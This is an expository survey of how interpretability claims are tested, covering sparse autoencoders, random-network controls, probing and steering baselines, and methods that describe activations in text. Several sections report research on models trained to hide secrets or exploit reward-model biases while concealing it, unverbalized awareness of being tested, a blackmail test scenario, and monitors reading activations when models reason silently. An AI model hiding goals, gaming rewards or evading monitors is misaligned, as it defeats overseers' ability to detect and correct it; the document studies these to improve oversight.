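The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second keeps most features inactive. Suppose x = (3, 4) and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. With λ = 0.1, the two-feature solution has a loss of 0.7 and the one-feature solution has a loss of 0.5, so training favours using the single feature. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest activations for each token.

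Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion sets of activations. They focused on an SAE with 4,096 features, some of which responded to Arabic script or DNA sequences. One of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

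### Testing a label

An SAE can have over 100,000 features, too many for people to label. In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short label. A language model then uses only the label to predict the feature's activations on new text. Bricken and colleagues scored each label by the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and features again did better than neurons.

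In versions that need less compute, the language model answers yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, it judges whether a passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether these are the ones that activate the feature. If the model, given a label such as "deadlines", is right about 45 of 50 passages that activate the feature and 43 of 50 that don't, the label's accuracy is 88%.

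These scores measure how well a label predicts when a feature is active, not whether the model learned the feature in training or uses it. A feature that responds only to the word "papers" would score very well, but even an untrained network can have such a feature, as long as it gives the word the same input vector each time.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Bricken and colleagues recognized that patterns in the text could produce sensible features by themselves, because an SAE learns from activations, which depend on both the text and the model. As a control, they shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of this SAE's features responded to single tokens such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers couldn't find a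 sensible interpretation for them. The researchers concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

They judged this control by looking at the features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the standard scores would reveal the difference. They trained SAEs on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

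| Version | What was random |
|---|---|
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | All weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Noise control | The input vectors, drawn afresh each time a token occurred, with the trained weights kept |

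For each SAE, they scored the labels of 100 features by AUROC, the chance that the language model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The scores for the three models with random weights were close to those for the trained model and much higher than for the noise control. In the largest model, the trained version's scores fell in the later layers. The scores for random and trained models stayed similar with ten times as much training data for two of the models, and with different SAE sizes for two others.

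Heap and colleagues also trained deliberately poor SAEs, with far fewer features and only four active at a time. These SAEs were clearly worse at reconstructing activations, but their labels scored about as well as before. The scores are therefore insensitive both to the quality of the SAE and to whether the model has learned anything.

One measure that did separate trained from random models was how many different tokens activate a feature. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

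H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. In the largest random model, features from the middle and later layers responded to "trainers", "Fest" or "tasks". Entropy doesn't measure abstractness directly, since the noise control had high entropy and its features made no sense. But only the trained model had features with both high entropy and labels that worked.

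Why would a random network have such orderly activations? Suppose the input vectors are already sparse combinations of features, x = Dz, where D contains the features' directions. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

This is the same sparse combination with new directions, so an SAE can still find it. In experiments with artificial data, a small random network with ReLUs gave fairly sparse outputs even when its inputs were plain noise. Heap and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether random transformers mostly preserve structure from the text or add some of their own.

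An early version of the paper suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model computes. The later version concludes only that high average scores don't prove that SAEs capture learned features, though they may well do so. This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because entropy showed a difference that the scores did not.

### SAEs with random parts

Another control keeps the trained model but prevents part of the SAE from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after a test on artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

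For the artificial data, they drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

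When every feature was equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features. A feature counted as found if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 features, while the fourth type, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%.

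The 7% to 9% figure makes the SAEs look worse than they are. The rarest features in this test occurred about three times in a million samples, and the SAEs mainly found the most common features. Given the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations. Still, the case where all features were equally common is a clear counterexample to the assumption that a good reconstruction means an SAE has found the right features.

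They then trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers, and compared them with three restricted versions. The *frozen decoder* keeps its feature directions at their random starting values. The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity with the random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The *frozen encoder* keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

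The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12. Probing accuracy is for a classifier that uses a single feature, and guessing gives 0.5. In the editing test, the experimenter copies some feature activations from one city to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris. The score averages two parts: whether the model now places Paris in Japan, and whether other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same.

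| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Labels for the soft-frozen SAE were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on the standard measures. This overstates the baselines' performance, because it takes the best of the three for each measure, and no single baseline came close on all of them. The appendix covers two models and repeats each test with three random seeds. There, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

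The strongest baseline, the soft-frozen decoder, is only partly random. If r is a random starting direction and f is any direction at right angles to it, the decoder can learn 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of matching a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough for a good score. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity with f to about 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. Partial matches therefore seem to explain only some of the baseline's success.

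Label accuracy depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. The two baselines with restricted decoders still learn their encoders, so the frozen-encoder baseline is the better control for this measure. It did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, though that is still a lot of apparently meaningful features for an encoder with random weights.

An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, since it fails the first part and passes the second. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485. Similar scores in those settings are weak evidence about random features, because hardly any SAE did better than making no edit.

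Korznikov and colleagues recommend training these baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap between them on each measure. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so most research groups could run this check.

### Probing with SAE features

If SAE features correspond to concepts, they should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained a linear probe on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five kinds of baseline classifier trained on the model's ordinary activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

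Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a researcher would get better test results with SAE probes as an extra option. Their imagined researcher picks whichever method does best on validation data, then uses it on the test data. This avoids the unfair advantage SAEs would get from trying many of them and reporting the best test result. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average than without SAE probes.

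The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, since a probe limited to meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, class splits as uneven as 95 to 5, and data with up to half the labels flipped. For the flipped labels, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data were corrupted too. SAE probes had no meaningful advantage on average in any of these conditions.

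They also did worse on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but 0.64 when the text was translated into French. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad.

An earlier Anthropic study had found that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on one dataset. It used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest activation on 60 of their tasks, SAE probes won on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. But the baseline still used only the last token. After they added a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE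 Probing*, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline, although they had wanted SAEs to win.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a similar result in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safety training), and held out some jailbreaks to test whether the probes worked on unfamiliar ones. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and took little compute to run, while probes on SAE features did worse. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

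### Steering with SAE features

Researchers also use SAE features for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to change its output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods on 500 concepts per layer, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from existing labels for the SAEs' features. For the methods that need training data, a language model generated 72 examples with each concept, and the Gemma models generated 72 without it.

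One task was to detect the concept in new text. The other was to steer the model into including the concept while it followed an unrelated instruction. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The table shows averages over the four layers:

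| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
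| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

ReFT-r1 was Wu and colleagues' own method, but SAEs also did worse than much simpler methods. The difference in means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, beat SAEs at both detection and steering. A classifier that only counted words detected concepts about as well as the best SAE features, so the detection task was not very demanding. In steering, the difference in means had a modest lead over SAEs, winning on 58.7% of concepts with ties counted as half a win.

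Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels account for at least some of the SAEs' poor results, because the labels tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns. When they instead used training data to find the feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. Linear probes were also excellent at detection but weak at steering, where they did worse than SAEs.

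### Choosing features by their effects

A feature that is active when a concept appears in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about that concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores these two roles separately. It multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output weights, which gives a list of tokens that the feature should make more likely. The *input score* measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the *output score* measures how well they match what the model writes when the feature is turned up.

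Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. This is a good explanation for the pattern in AxBench, where Wu and colleagues chose features by their labels or by how well the features detected the concept. Both criteria depend on when a feature is active, not on its effects. The experiments were limited to the Gemma 2 models and to steering with one feature at a time.

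*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best for producing it. A large SAE may split one concept among several similar features, so the paper proposes adding neighbouring features to the selection.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. When they used supervision to select and label features, SAEs came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. This is a large improvement, since LoRA averaged 0.615 in the original results, well over three times the SAEs' score. SAEs would still perform worse than prompting. Using supervision also removes some of the original appeal of SAEs, which was that they find concepts without labelled examples.

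A different defence is that researchers should use SAEs to find concepts nobody thought to look for. Wu and colleagues point out that the supervised methods in AxBench, unlike SAEs, need someone to name each concept in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues give two examples of what SAEs can find. In a dataset of human- and AI-written text, one of the most useful features responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to discover that the AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Another feature, which responded to ungrammatical text, led them to wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset.

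Logistic regression could also reveal both problems, but the researchers tried it only after the SAE had shown them what to look for. The comparison shows that an SAE wasn't necessary to detect the problems, but it doesn't show that someone using only logistic regression would have noticed them. On the mislabelled grammar examples, the single SAE feature was also considerably more accurate than logistic regression. A fair test of discovery would give separate groups of researchers different tools and count the problems each group found.

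### What SAE results can support

Random-network controls have shown that a high average label score is not enough by itself to conclude that a model learned its features in training. These controls are consistent with Bricken and colleagues' more careful claim that training adds structure, which Heap and colleagues' entropy results support in much larger models. Label scores are still useful for checking whether a description predicts a feature's activations, but to attribute the feature to training, a researcher also needs to compare the model with a random version of it.

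The claim that SAE features make better probes has become much narrower. Probes built on them do better on some datasets, but had no consistent advantage in any of the conditions that Kantamneni and colleagues tried. Whether SAEs generally lose to simple baselines at steering is contested, because the result depends heavily on how researchers choose the features. Prompting is the baseline that SAEs have yet to beat on AxBench.

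In response, Google DeepMind's team moved away from basic SAE research in 2025, while other groups continue to develop SAEs for steering and now choose features partly by their measured effects on a model's output.

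## Text descriptions of activations against input-only baselines

An SAE feature needs a label before anyone can interpret it. Several newer methods skip this step by having a language model describe an activation in words or answer questions about it. The results are easy to read, but a correct description isn't necessarily evidence about the model under study. The describing model may have relied on its own knowledge or on the input text, much of which the activation encodes.

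### How one model describes another's activations

These methods use two models. The *target model* processes a text, and the experimenter saves some of its activations. The experimenter then inserts those activations into a second prompt for the *describing model*, which is often a copy of the target.

*Patchscopes* (2024) requires no training if the same model produces and describes the activation. The experimenter patches the activation of the text's last token into a prompt such as "The name of the city is". In the usual test, they repeat this for every layer of the describing model and count a success if the correct answer appears in any output, so a model with 32 layers gets 32 attempts.

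LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced later in 2024, trains the describing model to answer questions about activations. As Barez and colleagues explain, each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. For instance, the target model might be told to talk like a pirate, and the describing model learns to answer "What is the assistant's tone?" The describing model receives one layer's activations for all the tokens and gives a single answer.

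Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describing models on about a million examples of a wider variety. These included yes-or-no questions and a task in which the model predicts the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it received. They add each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 10), then h′ = (3, 9). The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers don't need separate adjustments.

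### Three sources of a correct answer

Suppose the target model processes the text "Greetings from Seattle! Today we went up the Space Needle". The describing model receives the activations and the question "Which city is the Space Needle in?", and outputs "Seattle". It may have recovered the word "Seattle" from the activations, or it may have recovered only "Space Needle" and supplied the city from its own knowledge. Or the target model may have retrieved the city, so that the activations contain the result. The answer shows the target model's knowledge only in this third case.

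An *input-only baseline* gives a model the text and the question but no activations. Here it would also answer "Seattle", so the original test can't show that the activations contributed anything beyond the text. To separate the three sources, a researcher has to change the prompt and then the target model:

| Source of the answer | Original prompt | Without the first sentence | Without the first sentence, target retrained to place the Space Needle in Paris |
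|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Seattle | No reliable answer | No reliable answer |
| Describing model's knowledge | Seattle | Seattle | Seattle |
| Target model's knowledge | Seattle | Seattle | Paris |

The retraining must leave the describing model unchanged. If both models learn the new fact, "Paris" could come from either.

### Benchmarks that need no activations

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran controls of this kind on Patchscopes and LatentQA. They call information privileged if a researcher can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They began with a benchmark used in earlier evaluations of these methods. It asks for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. An answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens of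 the output.

With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and describing model, LatentQA averaged 0.64, Patchscopes 0.38 and the input-only baseline 0.64. With Ministral 8B, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68, respectively. With Llama, LatentQA beat the baseline on the two sets of questions about athletes, by 0.07 and 0.08. This may be partly because the baseline tended to give longer answers, which the 20-token limit penalizes.

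Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contain enough of the text to explain LatentQA's success. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15. Given only the reconstruction and the question, an ordinary copy of Llama again averaged 0.64. Reconstructions from a single token's activation were worse, and the average fell to about 0.3. Patchscopes had scored 0.38 with one activation and an attempt at every layer, but only about 0.1 when Li and colleagues patched from a single layer into a single layer.

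These results show that the benchmark can't separate descriptions that draw on the target model's knowledge from descriptions that don't, so scores on it aren't evidence of privileged information. The methods may still read that knowledge, but both models encode the same facts, so even a perfectly faithful description would score about the same as the baseline.

### Invented people

To give the two models different knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people and left the describing models unchanged. The dataset, PersonaQA, gives each person a country and five favourites, such as a food and a board game. In one version, these attributes fit stereotypes about the person's name. A second version shuffles them, and a third uses invented names and invented attributes. The table shows accuracy for Llama, averaged over the six attributes:

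| Version | Input-only baseline | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the success disappeared when the name no longer helped. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on sports and board games, probably because it gets many guesses and those categories have few common answers. When the target model had learned the shuffled attributes, the describing model's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones.

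The zeros in the last row are hard to interpret because a describing model might be unable to spell out an invented word even if the activations represent it. The activations may also contain little about these people. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on a larger version of the invented dataset, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and the probes were only 18% to 38% accurate.

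In the most telling control, Li and colleagues reversed the training difference, so that the describing model was trained on the invented people and the target model was not. Faithful descriptions should then score about zero, but LatentQA averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. When both models had been trained on the people, the averages were 0.24 and 0.35. Both methods therefore did about as well when the target model had no information about the people, although the comparison is rough and some correct answers must be guesses because there were so few possible answers.

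The study shows that high benchmark scores do not establish that the descriptions capture the target model's internal processing. It covers two models of about 8 billion parameters and mostly factual questions, so it leaves open whether better-trained describing models could pass the same controls.

### Models trained to keep a secret

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on information that fine-tuning had added to the target model. They trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, then applied it to fine-tuned copies. The oracle's own weights therefore contained none of the new information.

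In one test, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. This result is much better evidence than the factual benchmark because neither the prompt nor the oracle's training supplied the answer, although an oracle could occasionally guess a common word.

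In another test, Llama 3.3 70B had learned to follow hidden instructions in its prompt without revealing them. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. The test is weaker than it appears because the instructions were in base64, a standard text encoding that anyone can reverse, so an input-only baseline could find them by decoding the prompt.

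The oracles for open models reached about 14% on their own version of the shuffled PersonaQA, compared with 5% for untrained describing models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The low scores may be partly due to the target models, which correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people but did little better than chance when asked about the same facts in yes-or-no form.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompt. Subtraction removes much of what the two models share, including information about the prompt. An auditing agent given the oracle's answers about this difference could usually identify the kind of bad advice a model had learned to give, such as risky financial advice. The agent did about as well as it did with an earlier method that required tuning for each task.

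These tests support the claim that models describing activations can sometimes extract information that is in neither the prompt nor their own weights. This claim is narrower than the one the early benchmarks seemed to support, and the tests don't show that any particular answer is reliable. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low.

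### Questions that the text alone should not answer

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to discourage oracles from relying on the text. They had another language model split a target model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Replacing the LatentQA data with these questions raised the score on their own test suite from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Several other changes brought it to 0.435.

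They also found that the choice of metric can hide what an oracle detects. An earlier critique had reported near-chance accuracy on tasks such as recognizing sycophancy (a model telling users what they want to hear). On one such task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50 because it usually answered "No", but its AUROC was 0.83, so the relative scores of "Yes" and "No" contained a clear signal. An input-only baseline might find the same signal in the text.

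One comparison did include an input-only baseline. The task was to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when given the last token's activation. Given activations from the last 50 tokens, it averaged 2.10, which was higher than the same language model scored when answering from the full text. The result is promising, but it covers only one task and the score is still low.

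Repeated sampling can make the answers more trustworthy. On the secret-word task, 46.6% of individual answers were correct. When Bauer and colleagues kept only cases where at least 80% of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Agreement alone wouldn't solve the problem Li and colleagues identified, since a describing model can consistently repeat its own knowledge.

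### Text that has to rebuild the activation

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need questions with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the target model to turn an activation into a short text and another to turn the text back into an activation. The first copy gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original. After training, the reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

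This objective doesn't require the text to describe the target model's reasoning, because a description of the input can also help rebuild an activation. Training began with Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the input, and this stage alone typically brought the explained variance to 30% or 40%. The later texts sometimes quote the input word for word, but they can't reproduce all of it because they are shorter than the training inputs.

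During training, the texts scored better on five tests of whether they contained expected information, such as a user's occupation. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five, and they use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another. They also found that the texts make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which did not fall with training. Claims about broad themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Comparing the texts with the input cannot show whether their claims about the model's reasoning are true.

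One use of NLAs is to detect when a model represents a situation as a test but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the NLA texts for 50 tokens in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and flagged the response if any text referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

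A reader of the transcripts might also guess that they were tests, so the experimenters changed the model's internal state. Adding a vector associated with being evaluated increased the number of flagged responses, and subtracting it decreased the number. This shows that an NLA can detect such a vector in the activations. The result is weaker evidence about unaltered responses, because the experimenters had put the vector into the same layer that the NLA was describing. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic also tended to reduce the number of flagged responses, but that changed the text as well as the activations.

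### An audit where both models know the secret

In another test, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. The model had learned from an invented academic paper that reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, have 52 biases. Further training had taught it to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause even without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help.

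The NLA's training text did not include the invented paper, but both parts of the NLA started as copies of the audited model, so the describing model already knew about the paper. This is like the Space Needle example when both models learn that the Space Needle is in Paris. It may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the audited model has learned, because the copy's knowledge came from that model. But it weakens the claim that the audited model was representing the paper's contents when it added the chocolate.

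There is some evidence that the activations mattered. An NLA trained on a later layer presumably started with the same knowledge, but its descriptions mentioned individual biases and not reward models. A cleaner control would start the NLA from the version of Haiku that was never trained on the paper.

### Current use at Anthropic

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian or another language to English prompts. The NLA texts referred to the user's supposed native language long before the reply switched, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They then found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had not. This finding is good support for the hypothesis, whatever the source of the NLA's text, because the search of the training data could have contradicted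 it.

Such checks take time, and running NLAs takes a lot of compute, at about 500 tokens of text per activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also count the difficulty of telling real claims from false ones among the main obstacles to using NLAs in practice. However, the need for tools that read activations is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only a model's output may miss more. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

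## Which checks have caught errors and which are untested

About a dozen checks have contradicted interpretability claims, including asking a model to answer from the text alone. The table lists each check with its outcomes, its known faults and roughly what resources it requires.

| Check | Claim it contradicted | Outcome | Known faults | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomizing a classifier's weights | Guided Backpropagation maps show why a network chose a class | Overturned for ordinary photographs | Rewards noisy maps; early features survive if randomization starts at the output | One new map per random copy |
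| Removing pixels and retraining | Pixels with larger gradients matter more | Narrowed | Duplicate pixels; masks that leak the label; bias toward blurry masks | High (2,700 networks in the original study) |
| Changing attention weights | A large weight identifies the reason for a prediction | Overturned | Uninformative if the model doesn't need attention | Low for shuffling; a newly trained model for an adversary |
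| Giving words random labels | An accurate probe shows that a network learned grammar | Narrowed | The score depends on the network as well as the probe | One extra probe |
| Deleting a property from activations | A model uses whatever a probe can detect | Overturned | May delete other information too | Repeated probe training |
| Separating truth from its correlates | Consistency singles out what a model knows | Overturned | Covers only the shortcuts someone has thought of | New test data |
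| Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact | Tracing a fact shows which layer to edit | Overturned for short factual statements | Edits worked at nearly every layer, which left little to predict | One edit per fact and layer |
| Removing the part of a patched direction that later weights ignore | A successful patch shows that the model uses that direction | Contested | Can reject a genuine direction; can miss a link between unrelated features | One extra patch |
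| Changing the ablation method | A 26-head circuit recovers 87% of name completion | Narrowed | Replacement values can mislead or help the circuit | Repeated runs, mostly without training |
| Training SAEs on random networks | Features that are easy to label show what a model learned | Narrowed | Random networks may preserve structure from the text | One new SAE per copy |
| Comparing SAEs with simple baselines | SAE features make better probes and steering directions | Narrowed for probes, contested for steering | Depends on how researchers choose features; doesn't test discovery | Low |
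| Answering from the text alone | Correct descriptions show what the target model knows | Narrowed | A faithful description may score no higher | One prompt per question |

Most of these checks take little more work than repeating the original analysis. The main exceptions are the two that require new networks or new SAEs. The overturned claims were mostly general rules, which one clear counterexample can refute. Claims about degree, such as how much of a task a circuit accounts for, tended to hold in a weaker form.

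### How often researchers run checks

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviews more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major AI conferences over seven years. One in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, such as a few explanations that looked sensible, and one in five evaluated explanations with users. These papers predate most research on circuits and SAEs.

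Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers from that newer research, including the original studies of the name-completion circuit and of SAE features. They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from a measurement. For patching, one such condition is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. No paper had a section on these assumptions. None had a falsifiability test by Lin and Liu's standard, though three had a partial one. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it, and three more did so with caveats.

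At least two of the ten papers ran checks, despite the result of zero out of ten. Lin and Liu coded the name-completion study as having no falsifiability test, although it reported a strict test of completeness that its own circuit failed. They gave the same code to Bricken and colleagues, although that study had trained an SAE on a transformer with shuffled weights. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and a single person coded them.

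Two other coders then classified 30 papers without seeing each other's labels. They also found no section on identification assumptions, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed one in the main text. They often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions, with agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither the review nor the audit gives the share of papers that run a control like those in the table.

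### Controls in system cards

AI developers publish system cards that describe a model's abilities and safety test results. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was Anthropic's first to use evaluation tools from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the main result, which is that suppressing one vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour and made the model mention being tested less often. The other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects. This is good evidence that the effect was not just due to disturbing the activations. But when only one of several vectors works, it should be compared with the strongest of an equal number of random vectors, because the best of several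 attempts will look better than average by chance.

A random direction may also be too easy a control. The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* reports that a vector made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress awareness of testing. That article is an AI-generated summary, so its details need confirmation. If the result holds, it could still be compatible with Anthropic's, because later layers probably respond much more to the difference between two real sentences than to a random vector.

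Steering a model in a random direction can also change its output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that steered a language model toward or away from a type of story event labelled "social". At the two highest strengths, a random direction reduced such events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points compared with no steering. The chosen direction still worked much better. At the lower of these two strengths, social events were 24 points more frequent than with the random direction when steering toward them, and 18 points less frequent when steering away. The experiment used only one random direction, so it can't show how much the effects of random directions vary.

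*SteerCheck* (2026) examines a control that is harder to beat, in which the experimenter builds a vector by the usual procedure but randomizes the sign of each difference between paired example texts. This control can retain some of the target direction. In the extreme case where every pair differs by the same vector, randomly flipping signs can only shrink or reverse the average, so rescaling it to the usual length restores the target direction or its exact opposite.

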